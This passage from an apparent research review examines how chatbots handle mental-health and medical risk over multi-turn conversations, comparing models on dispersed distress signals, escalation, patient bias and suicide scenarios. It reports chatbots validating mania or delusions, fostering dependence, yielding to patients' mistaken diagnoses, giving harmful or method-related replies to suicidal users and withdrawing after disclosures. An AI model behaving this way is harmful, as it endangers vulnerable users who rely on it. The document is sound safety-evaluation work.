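In concentrated disclosure, the person makes all five remarks in the message at turn 21. In dispersed disclosure, they make one at each of turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. In the mildest depression scenario, for example, the person mentions in passing that they are keeping to themselves, and in later remarks a foggy head, little appetite, no motivation and poor sleep. The strongest domestic abuse scenario includes a partner who controls the person's spending and goes through their phone. None of the remarks describes an immediate crisis such as a plan for suicide.

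The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London, who often help people with practical tasks and have to decide when small worries need attention. The five possible responses, from weakest to strongest, were no acknowledgement, empathy only, gentle signposting, firm signposting and safeguarding first. Gentle signposting could be a caring question or a tentative suggestion to talk to someone. Firm signposting meant telling the person to seek help. A reply counted as safeguarding first only if it also dealt with the concern before the task.

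Two of the support workers independently chose the response they would expect in each scenario. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the weaker choice in the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified each model's reply at turn 21. It might have favoured two of the tested models, which belong to the same family. However, the paper's first author classified 80 replies without knowing whether the remarks had come in one message or over a conversation, and agreed closely with Sonnet's classifications (weighted kappa of 0.93).

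The table shows how often six models met the support workers' standard and how often they offered at least gentle signposting, across more than 7,400 conversations, including controls.

| Model | Met standard, concentrated | Met standard, dispersed | At least gentle, concentrated | At least gentle, dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
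| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |

For four of the models, the score with all the remarks in one message would be a very poor predictor of the score with the remarks spread over a conversation. GPT-5.5 met the standard about 20 times as often when the remarks came in one message. The two Claude models each scored about ten points lower when the remarks were spread out.

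The size of the drop depends partly on the pass mark. GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 59% to 3% against the support workers' standard, but from 100% to 71% when gentle signposting was enough. The support workers expected more than gentle signposting in eight of the nine scenarios, so many replies that offered some support still failed. To avoid relying on one pass mark, Peart and colleagues also calculated Cliff's delta, the probability that a randomly chosen concentrated reply is stronger than a randomly chosen dispersed one, minus the probability that it is weaker. A value of 0 means that neither tends to be stronger, and 1 means that the concentrated reply always is. The value was 0.75 for Grok, 0.61 for GPT-5.5, 0.35 for Opus and 0.09 for Sonnet.

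When the remarks were spread over a conversation instead of given in one message, the share of Opus's replies that put safeguarding first fell from 92% to 56%. Its pass rate understates this change because many of the weaker replies still passed. For GPT-5.5, the share fell from 31% to 0.4%, or one reply out of 270.

The concentrated messages might have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had edited them to read naturally and had opened some with an extra summary, such as the person calling themselves a mess. To test this, Peart and colleagues repeated the experiment with the five dispersed remarks joined word for word. Replies to dispersed remarks were still weaker for all six models. The four models with large gaps met the standard in 31–51% of concentrated conversations and 3–7% of dispersed ones. Opus met it in 97% of concentrated conversations and 86% of dispersed ones,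 and Sonnet in 67% and 58%. The gap, measured by Cliff's delta, shrank to 0.66 for Grok and 0.52 for GPT-5.5, so the wording may explain part of their original gap, although GPT-5.5's replies to dispersed remarks also seemed slightly stronger in the repeat.

The check doesn't separate the effect of spreading the remarks out from the effect of placing them further from the reply. In the concentrated version, all five remarks come right before the reply, but in the dispersed version four of them are at least five turns old. Researchers could test distance by putting all five remarks in the first message and scoring the reply at turn 21. If that reply were as weak as in the dispersed version, the main problem would be that models give old remarks too little weight, not that they fail to combine scattered ones.

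Scoring only turn 21 also leaves out the earlier replies. Spreading the facts over the conversation gives a model five chances to respond, and a model that suggested seeing a doctor at turn 11 might reasonably not repeat the advice ten turns later. Some models did react early. In one conversation the researchers checked by hand, the model declined to help plan the trip after a strong remark at turn 1. GPT-5.5's 3% counts only conversations in which the last reply met the standard, so the share in which the user received adequate support at some point could be higher.

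The scripted user makes this harder to judge. If the model asks how the person is coping, the next message may be about hashtags or missing ingredients. A real person might have answered, and the model could then have given firmer advice. The model might also take the change of subject as a sign that the person doesn't want to talk about it. The first author checked 30 conversations for obvious breakdowns, using a language model to flag odd exchanges. It flagged 55 across 750 user turns, and the author considered none serious enough to affect the conversation.

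Peart and colleagues also tested the models through a programming interface without a system prompt, so the gaps could be smaller or larger in the corresponding apps. They disabled reasoning too, so the models did not work through the conversation before replying. Reasoning might help a model connect remarks from different turns.

The results for OpenAI's models differ from those of Liu and colleagues, who found no loss for ChatGPT in real dialogue, but the tests also differed. Liu and colleagues tested a newer model in the consumer app, and every message in their scripts was about the person's distress, while Peart and colleagues' user wants help with dinner and a budget. GPT-5.5 may connect facts about distress well enough when distress is the subject, but rarely put distress ahead of a task the user has asked for. The studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

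Peart and colleagues suggest that models may differ partly because of their developers' instructions. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude should volunteer information that a user would want and protect the user's interests, whereas under OpenAI's, the assistant must not override what the user or developer has asked for. The researchers propose testing one model under two system prompts, one telling it to attend to the user's well-being even if the user has not raised it, and the other telling it to help only with the request. If only the replies to remarks spread over a conversation changed, the instructions would explain at least part of the gap.

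They also suspect that developers have concentrated on explicit crises, where a policy is easier to write and defend. This would explain why GPT-5.5, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama often fell short even when all five remarks came in one message.

### Restraint or a missed warning

A weaker reply to scattered hints could also be good judgement. A friend helping someone with a budget wouldn't usually tell them to call a helpline because they had slept badly. Each of the milder remarks has an innocent explanation, and the person has asked for something else. Unnecessary warnings can do harm too. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI therapist called Ash, the instructions to the LLM judge state that being flagged is jarring and distressing for someone who is not suicidal. Liu and colleagues write that too many crisis messages can interrupt people who are opening up and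 weaken their trust.

The support workers' ratings count against this explanation. The workers expected at least gentle signposting in every scenario, whether the remarks were concentrated or dispersed. Only one of the two raters expected anything different when the remarks were dispersed, and in only one of the nine scenarios. For dispersed signs of severe depression, that rater would have accepted firm signposting instead of safeguarding first. Practitioners assess some other risks in a similar way. A British checklist for domestic abuse normally leads to a referral after 14 or more "yes" answers, and the order in which the facts came out doesn't affect the total.

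However, the support workers knew the aim of the study and had helped to develop the remarks. It is easier to decide what reply known warning signs deserve than to notice the signs while helping someone cook, just as it is easier to rate a reply in the SIRI-2 than to think of one on a call. Two people from one London service also can't represent every view of what is intrusive.

Human professionals also miss patterns. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of those reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if someone had considered the earlier assessments together. So although the support workers' standard is a reasonable target for an assistant, a person in the same chat might not have met it.

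Restraint could explain a change from firm to gentle signposting, but it explains silence poorly. When the remarks were spread over the conversation, 57% of Grok's replies did not acknowledge the person's distress, compared with 1% when the remarks were in one message. A short question about how the person was doing would have counted as gentle signposting and need not have delayed the task. The strongest scenarios also included remarks that few people would dismiss as a bad night, such as the person saying they hear sounds they don't think are there.

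A reply passes if it is at least as strong as the support workers expected, so a model that interrupted every task to discuss safety would score 100%. Opus put safeguarding first in 92% of concentrated conversations. The nine scenarios had equal numbers of conversations, so these must include at least about a quarter of its replies to the mildest signs of depression, for which the support workers expected only gentle signposting. Peart and colleagues also ran conversations without any warning signs, but don't report how often the models raised concerns in them. Opus may have met the standard so often partly because it is quick to intervene.

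Liu and colleagues' control scripts allow a rough check on whether models are simply less likely to flag risk in dialogue. If they were, they would recognise fewer real risks and raise fewer false alarms. Adequate recognition of real risk fell from 84.7% with reconstructed prompts to 70.8% in real dialogue, while false recognition fell only from 21.7% to 18.3%.

Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from the readiness to raise an alarm. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of correct alarms, F is the rate of false alarms, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Reluctance to raise an alarm is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. With Liu and colleagues' figures, d′ falls from about 1.8 to 1.5, and reluctance rises from about −0.1 to 0.2.

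On this estimate, the systems were more reluctant to raise an alarm in dialogue and somewhat worse at telling suicidal people from others in severe distress. The calculation is approximate because it relies on four control scripts and pools three systems that behaved differently. It also takes correct alarms from the last three turns of each script but false alarms from all five.

A better test would add everyday conversations in which the person makes a few mild remarks that don't add up to anything worrying. Peart and colleagues recommend this for future evaluations, and suggest that people who have experienced mental health difficulties take part in deciding which replies are helpful and which are intrusive. A model with good judgement would offer support to someone who stops seeing friends, skips meals and can't sleep, but would just help with the request if someone mentioned a single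 late night.

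## What changes as a dialogue escalates

The fifth condition of transfer is that earlier turns do not change how a model behaves. Suppose the assistant in the conversation about the lease shortens the letter at turn 12 and ignores the remark about the calendar. This could be an ordinary lapse that was just as likely at turn 1 and had twelve chances to happen. The model might have given too little weight to the lost sleep and the cat because they came up several turns ago. It might have stayed consistent with its own earlier replies, in which it dropped one worry and praised the preparations. Or it might have given in to a person who had already said they were fine and only wanted the letter.

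Multi-turn failures can have different causes, and each leaves different evidence. If a long conversation only gives a model more chances to fail, its failure rate per turn stays the same while the share of conversations with at least one failure grows. If the model makes less use of old information, its replies get worse when the same fact appears further back and improve when someone repeats it. Kalinich and colleagues saw such a recovery when they restated their instructions. To test whether the model is trying to stay consistent with its earlier replies, researchers would change only those replies and keep every user message the same. To test whether it yields to pressure, they would keep the facts and the length the same and change only whether the user pushes for a particular answer. If the model yields, its errors should move towards that answer.

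A single score for a whole conversation can't distinguish between these explanations. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) had 12 language models act as therapists for simulated patients, and found that the models did worse in longer conversations and with severely ill patients. But its LLM judge rated each conversation as a whole, and a longer conversation has more replies that could lower the rating.

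Later messages may also be harder. By turn 12, a person has often disclosed more or is asking for something riskier than at turn 1, and the model might answer the same message just as badly in a new conversation. If so, the fifth condition would hold, and a test writer would only need to choose harder items. Liu and colleagues' isolated messages provide a check on this, but most of the studies below have no such check.

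### More concerning replies in later turns

One of these studies, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), introduces SIM-VAIL, short for "simulated vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops". SIM-VAIL is designed to find conversations in which ordinary supportiveness worsens a user's illness. In an invented example, a person with mania writes that they have hardly slept and are about to put their savings into a business. The chatbot praises their energy, they describe a bigger plan, and the chatbot helps with it. Each reply might suit a healthy person with a business idea, but together the replies encourage someone with mania to risk their savings.

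The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot:

- agreement with a mistaken belief
- permission for a risky action, or help with it
- reassurance that lets them avoid something
- a close or exclusive relationship with the chatbot
- agreement that their symptoms are minor
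- admiration for their distress or extreme state of mind

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of 30 types of user three times with each of nine chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, in 810 conversations. Its instructions were to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply, but not to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Conversations ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, and their median length was eight turns. An LLM judge scored each exchange from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including one for concerning behaviour overall.

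Scores for concerning behaviour rose with turn number. The rise was steeper for simulated users with mania and psychosis than for the other three groups, and it came earlier and more sharply when users wanted closeness or admiration for their state of mind. Scores were lower when the simulated user was a healthy adult seeking the same things. Scores also differed greatly between chatbots, with Grok 4 scoring highest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest. Sonnet 4.5's average was close to the minimum of 1, so a rise over the conversation is not inevitable. Because Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.9 in that test, up from 1.02 but still below the 3.02 of the next best model in the original test.

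The exact strength of the trend is uncertain because the paper reports a total of 6,329 turns, but the statistical test for turn number implies about 7,300.

The rule for ending conversations also affects the trend. A conversation that stops at its first serious failure ends on a high score, so scores would seem to climb even if failures occurred at random. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a reviewer raised a related concern that chatbots might have calmed the conversations if they had continued. The researchers therefore extended the stopped conversations to ten turns. Average scores for whole conversations rose by only 0.23 points, and scores on the added turns stayed close to the last original score. If the failures had been random lapses, scores should have fallen afterward, so the result supports the view that the conversations had changed in a lasting way. It doesn't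 show whether the chatbot or the user kept the scores high, because the simulated user kept pushing.

An average can also rise smoothly when no single conversation does, for example if each one jumps from safe to unsafe at a different turn. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the conversations by how their scores developed, and found four groups:

- *Low risk*: scores hardly rose.
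- *Gradual escalation*: concern built up over the turns.
- *Early escalation*: concern appeared after the first turn and stayed high.
- *Recovery*: scores rose and then fell.

These four groups are a convenient description rather than distinct kinds of conversation. The researchers tried between three and ten groups, and four fitted best, but the average silhouette width, which measures how well groups separate, was only 0.32 out of 1. When they used the extended conversations, 83.5% stayed in the same group.

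The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier conversation. What the chatbot said at turn 3 therefore couldn't worsen the score of its reply at turn 8, so the later exchanges must themselves have looked more concerning. But the judge could miss harm that depends on repetition, such as reassuring an anxious person for the sixth time. The method also can't separate a change in the chatbot from a change in the user, whose messages may have become more extreme. Sending the late messages in new conversations would have tested this, but SIM-VAIL has no such comparison.

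### How doctors rated the same exchanges

To check the judge, 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. They did not know which chatbot had written a reply or how the judge had scored it. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The doctors found the simulated users fairly realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average.

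Disagreement among the doctors limits how high the judge's correlation with them could be, so 0.49 is better than it looks. If a single doctor's rating has a reliability of 0.41, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. Correcting for this gives a correlation of about 0.77 between the judge and the quality the doctors were trying to rate. However, the researchers chose exchanges from across the judge's whole scale, which usually produces higher correlations than a random sample would. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

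The doctors also saw only one exchange at a time, so their ratings support the individual scores but not the claim that whole conversations became harmful. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored 270 complete conversations, and his scores were fairly consistent with the judge's (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is complete consistency). But he had also helped write the user profiles and select the dimensions, so a psychiatrist from outside the project would have been a stronger check.

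### Rewriting one message

Weilnhammer and colleagues then changed single messages to find out what drove the concerning replies. In each of 482 conversations, they located the first reply that scored at least 7. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a calmer version of the user message just before that reply, and the chatbot answered both versions. In the other, Sonnet wrote a safer version of the reply itself, and the conversation continued from both versions.

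Both changes made the chatbot's next reply less concerning, but the calmer user message had a much larger effect. Dividing each reported t statistic by the square root of 482 gives the average difference in units of its own standard deviation, about 1.7 for the calmer user message and 0.4 for the safer chatbot reply. The comparison is rough because the chatbot answered the calmer message immediately, but after the safer reply it first received another message from a user instructed to keep pushing.

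The large effect of the user's latest message is moderately encouraging for single-turn testing. If much of the danger comes from what the user has just written, a test writer could test for some of it with messages from late in real conversations. But both versions of the conversation kept the same earlier turns, so the experiment doesn't show how the chatbot would answer those messages without any history.

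The experiment with the safer chatbot reply comes closer to testing whether models stay consistent with their own words. In the version of the paper that reviewers saw, the safer reply lowered scores by 0.68 points at the next reply and by a still detectable 0.42 points at the fifth. These are modest changes for conversations that had just reached 7 or more out of 10. Some of the improvement may have come from the simulated user, which wrote a new message after each version of the reply. In an exploratory analysis in the *Peer Review File*, these messages were slightly less forceful after the safer version. Keeping the next user message identical would have isolated the effect of the chatbot's words.

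A test by Anthropic has a similar limitation. Models continued real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, and they differed in how well they recovered from a bad start. To show that the earlier replies caused the failures, Anthropic would also have to give each model the same conversations with those replies improved.

### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

The clearest evidence of yielding comes from medical consultations. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used 1,273 multiple-choice cases modelled on the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and six models, including GPT-4o mini, each played the doctor. The doctor spoke with the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four answers.

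In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully and without favouring any explanation. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers from the start, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest, but left out no relevant facts. The researchers also gave each model the written case as a single message.

Accuracy on the written cases and in the neutral consultations differed by no more than six points, whereas GPT-4o lost much of its accuracy in the neurosurgery interviews. The results probably differ because Zuo and colleagues' patients began with a detailed account, so the models needed little further information. With biased patients, accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points. These consultations had the same number of rounds as the neutral ones, so their length can't explain the loss.

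The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last two columns, a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished consultation and answered in place of the model that had spoken with the patient.

| Model in the consultation | Own answer, neutral patient | Own answer, biased patient | o1-mini's answer, neutral patient | o1-mini's answer, biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
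| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

The errors also leaned towards the patient's belief. Between 47% and 81% of the models' wrong answers matched it, compared with the 33% that Zuo and colleagues would expect if the models picked wrong answers at random. That baseline is too low, because they deliberately gave the patient the most misleading wrong answer, which would attract more errors anyway. The patient still clearly influenced GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61% of all cases, compared with errors of any kind in only 36% of cases with a neutral patient. At least 25 of those 61 percentage points must therefore come from the biased consultation.

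The results for o1-mini suggest that the earlier conversation can mislead a model that took no part in it. When o1-mini held the consultations itself, its score fell only about two points with the biased patient, from 87.2% to 85.1%. When it read consultations held by the other models, its score fell by 5 to 15 points. The other models may have endorsed the patient's theory in their replies, or failed to ask questions that would have brought out the neglected facts.

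It is hard to tell here whether a model is yielding or staying consistent with its earlier replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 39 points when it answered after its own consultations, while o1-mini lost only 15 on the same kind of transcript. o1-mini may have lost less because it had no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with, or because it reasons better. Giving the transcript to a new copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo as someone else's consultation would help decide between these explanations.

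Instructions helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about the patient's possible bias raised it by 7.8 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 2.5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini.

Developers have since replaced these models. The study also has no version in which the biased patient states everything in one message, so it can't show whether three rounds of insistence do more damage than one. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the patients were unusually fixed in their beliefs. The models chose diagnoses and treatments rather than a level of care, so the study doesn't show whether a patient who insists that nothing is wrong could also talk a model out of recommending the emergency department.

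### Withdrawing while acknowledging more

A model's behavior can improve in one respect and get worse in another during the same conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees in the United States played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client revealed seven suicide risk factors, one per turn, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a psychiatric hospital stay. The order varied between clients. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and recorded whether the reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, suggested help or invited the client to say more.

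The model invited the user to say more in only 14% of 829 replies, and by the seventh turn it was 16% as likely to do so as at the first. When the seventh message disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated probability of an invitation was 0.8%. The researchers regard this as a form of withdrawal that could leave a person feeling rejected after opening up.

By contrast, the model became more likely to acknowledge risk as the dialogue went on, with the odds rising by about 62% every two turns. At the first turn, it had a 27% chance of acknowledging a disclosure of past suicidal thoughts. At the estimated rate of increase, that chance would reach about 61% six turns later. A first-turn test would therefore have underestimated how often the model acknowledged risk later and overestimated how often it invited the person to continue. Empathy hardly changed, because nearly every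 reply expressed it.

The number of disclosed risk factors rose as the dialogue got longer, so the study can't show whether the disclosures or the length changed the replies. The model may have acknowledged more because it had more information, which would be an appropriate use of the earlier conversation. Adding neutral messages between the disclosures would separate the two effects. The therapists also rated replies to their own messages, and they tested only one model.

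Researchers may disagree about whether it is safer for a chatbot to invite the user to keep talking. The OLMo-2 study counts such an invitation as good practice, while SIM-VAIL penalises chatbots for encouraging dependence. A reply such as "I'm always here if you want to talk more" could count in a chatbot's favour in one study and against it in the other.

### Suicidal thoughts and suicide plans

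Companies design companion chatbots for friendship or romance rather than for tasks, and users may return mainly for the relationship. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared two such products, Replika and Character.AI, with four general-purpose chatbots. They tested Character.AI with three characters. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of the products. In half of the 960 conversations, the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half, they were planning suicide.

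An LLM judge marked every harmful behaviour in the replies, such as validating hopelessness, discouraging contact with other people or providing information about methods. One reply could receive several marks. The next table shows the average number of marks per conversation for the five products for which the researchers give figures at both stages.

| Product | Suicidal thoughts | Suicide plan |
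|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |

GPT-5.5 behaved better when the danger was more explicit, while the other four behaved worse. Replika had fewer harmful behaviours than Grok when the person only had suicidal thoughts, but more when they had a plan. A test that covers only one stage could therefore give a misleading ranking, even if it uses full conversations.

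Chatbots that recognised the danger could still respond harmfully. The judge classed Grok as recognising the risk in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours. Among the general-purpose chatbots, better recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.17). Asking a model whether a message is suicidal would therefore be a poor way to predict how it goes on to treat the person.

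Harmful behaviours from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were concentrated in fewer conversations than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 harmful behaviours per conversation. If these had been spread at random, about 75% of conversations would have contained at least one, but only 46.7% did. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, which would put at least one in about 88% of conversations, but only 48.3% had any. Part of this concentration may come from single replies marked for several harmful behaviours, and from pooling people and stages that differ in difficulty.

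Liao and colleagues compared conversations about thoughts with separate conversations about plans, rather than following one person from one stage to the other. They also don't report scores by turn or send the same messages individually. Their study therefore shows how products handle more severe content over 20 turns, but not whether the earlier turns made the replies worse. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours but didn't check the judge's scores against their own. The researchers also say the judge may be more sensitive to explicit conversations about plans, and the simulated person may act differently in them.

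### Developers' tests of long conversations

Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after concluding that longer ones were more likely to depart from the intended tone, according to Morrin and colleagues. OpenAI has said that its models' safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI also published a test on suicide and self-harm with conversations of up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version's share remained more stable. The falling share means that the August version's later replies were more likely to fail, whereas one score per conversation could worsen just because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. The later messages might have been harder, but both versions faced the same kind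 of test, so the difference between them shows that a developer can reduce the decline.

Anthropic's multi-turn figures from December 2025 are overall scores, so they don't show when in the conversation the failures occurred. They can be used to compare Claude models on the same test, but not to tell whether Claude declines more or less than ChatGPT over a long conversation, because the two companies used different scenarios and standards.

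### Scoring the path instead of the end point

Morrin and colleagues argue that evaluators should follow the whole course of a conversation instead of grading only its last reply. Suppose that each chatbot reply in three ten-turn conversations is scored out of 10 for how concerning it is. In the first conversation, every reply scores 2 except the last, which scores 7. In the second, every reply from turn 2 onwards scores 7. In the third, replies score 7 from turn 3 to turn 8 and 2 otherwise. Grading only the last reply would give the first two conversations the same score and make the third look safe, although its user received six concerning replies.

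They compare this with medical training, where examiners watch a trainee's whole interview with an actor rather than judging one scripted line. They want evaluators to report when a chatbot first confirms a delusion or helps with something harmful, when it first offers support, and whether it continues to do so. One existing test, Psychosis-bench, does this over 12 turns. They also suggest using medical researchers' methods for studying the time until an event to estimate how many turns usually pass before the first warning sign. These methods would suit SIM-VAIL because many of its conversations ended at a failure, and each of those would provide a time to failure.

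Knowing the turn at which a model fails could help developers more than a final grade, because a model that fails at turn 2 needs a different repair from one that starts well and fails at turn 9. Morrin and colleagues also point out that a refusal can count as a safe ending in a test while abandoning the person. They cite research finding that patients who stop psychotherapy early tend to do worse, but they don't claim that this proves the same of chatbot refusals. They would keep end-point tests for acute dangers, where even one harmful reply may be too many.

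Scoring every turn has not yet proved useful for prediction. In SIM-VAIL, the average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the judge's score for the whole conversation, so an evaluator who only wants to know how concerning a conversation was overall gains little from scoring each turn. The method also needs graders who agree about individual turns, and the clinicians in *DistressBench* did not.

Short conversations may also be a poor guide to very long ones. A 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 had over several months exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A rise over ten turns might continue, level off or reverse over that many messages. Morrin and colleagues therefore recommend checking short tests against real transcripts and occasional, much longer tests.

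They also doubt that text alone can show how much harm a conversation does, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They propose asking participants after short conversations how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue. To study longer periods, they suggest that patients could donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. Such data could show whether a gradual rise in concerning replies predicts harm to the user better than the single worst reply does. None of the simulations described here can test this.

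## Whether the test dialogues resemble real ones and can be scored

When an item score fails to predict how a model behaves in a test dialogue, the problem may be with the dialogue rather than the item. The person in the dialogue may behave unlike any real user, or the graders may disagree so much that no test could predict their scores. The sixth condition of transfer rules out both problems.

### The same cases with and without a person

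*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about real users. Its experiment involved 1,298 members of the British public and used ten medical scenarios about common conditions. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case.

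Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient and chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for as long as they liked. They then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also tested the models without human participants, first by giving them the full scenarios directly and then by having another language model play the participant. Developers have since replaced all three models.

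| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

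The figure of under 34.5% scores the answers participants reached with a model's help, which could be wrong after good advice or right after bad advice. The fall from 94.9% therefore doesn't measure how much worse the models themselves behaved in conversation. For this reason, Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, or about 69% on average. About 26 points of the fall of at least 60 had therefore occurred by the time the models made their suggestions, and the other 34 or more occurred between the suggestions and the participant's answer.

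Only the 26 points concern the model's own conduct, and they depend partly on what users told it. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model answered correctly at first, then added wrong suggestions when the user gave more detail. In two others, users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report on the research, the model sent the user with the "worst headache ever" to hospital and told the one with a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

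Users are only partly to blame for the remaining loss, since someone who receives several possible diagnoses without a clear order still has to choose among them alone. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

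The right result to measure depends on what the test is meant to predict. A developer can use the model's replies to predict whether an assistant will speak up about suicide. To predict whether people will reach a hospital, a health service needs to know what they decide with the assistant's help. A test of the model alone isn't enough for that prediction, however many turns it has, because it leaves out what people do with the advice.

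### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether multiple-choice questions could have predicted the participants' results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

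This was a case forecast, because the researchers compared scenarios rather than models. It was also a fairly weak test. The 236 questions covered ten scenarios, or about 24 questions each if none counted twice, and a model that would get 80% right in the long run can easily score eight percentage points higher or lower on 24 questions. With only ten scenarios per model, a correlation must also reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The exam questions clearly failed to predict the level of success, but the test could have missed a moderate relationship between exam scores and scenario difficulty.

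The simulated users received the scenario and the two questions, and could consult the same three models. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total. They then fitted a line predicting human participants' accuracy on each scenario from simulated users' accuracy. For the course of action, the slopes (with 95% margins) were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 in the same order, again with wide margins.

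A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated users did ten points better on a scenario, people tended to do 3.3 points better. It is not a correlation of 0.33. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the predicted scores and divided by the spread of the predicting ones:

slope = r × (SD of people's scores ÷ SD of simulated scores)

In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated users chose the right course of action either every time or never, so their scores had a standard deviation of nearly 50 points. If, for illustration, people's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a slope of 0.33 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.66. The simulated users may therefore have been better at identifying scenarios where people would struggle to choose the right course of action than the small slopes suggest. However, they predicted poorly how often people would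 succeed, and they showed no sign of predicting how well people would name conditions.

The all-or-nothing results show one way the simulation went wrong. Ten runs of one language model resemble one person trying ten times, whereas the human participants differed in what they noticed and how they asked about it. Some mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model could answer. One apparently withheld information on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it later.

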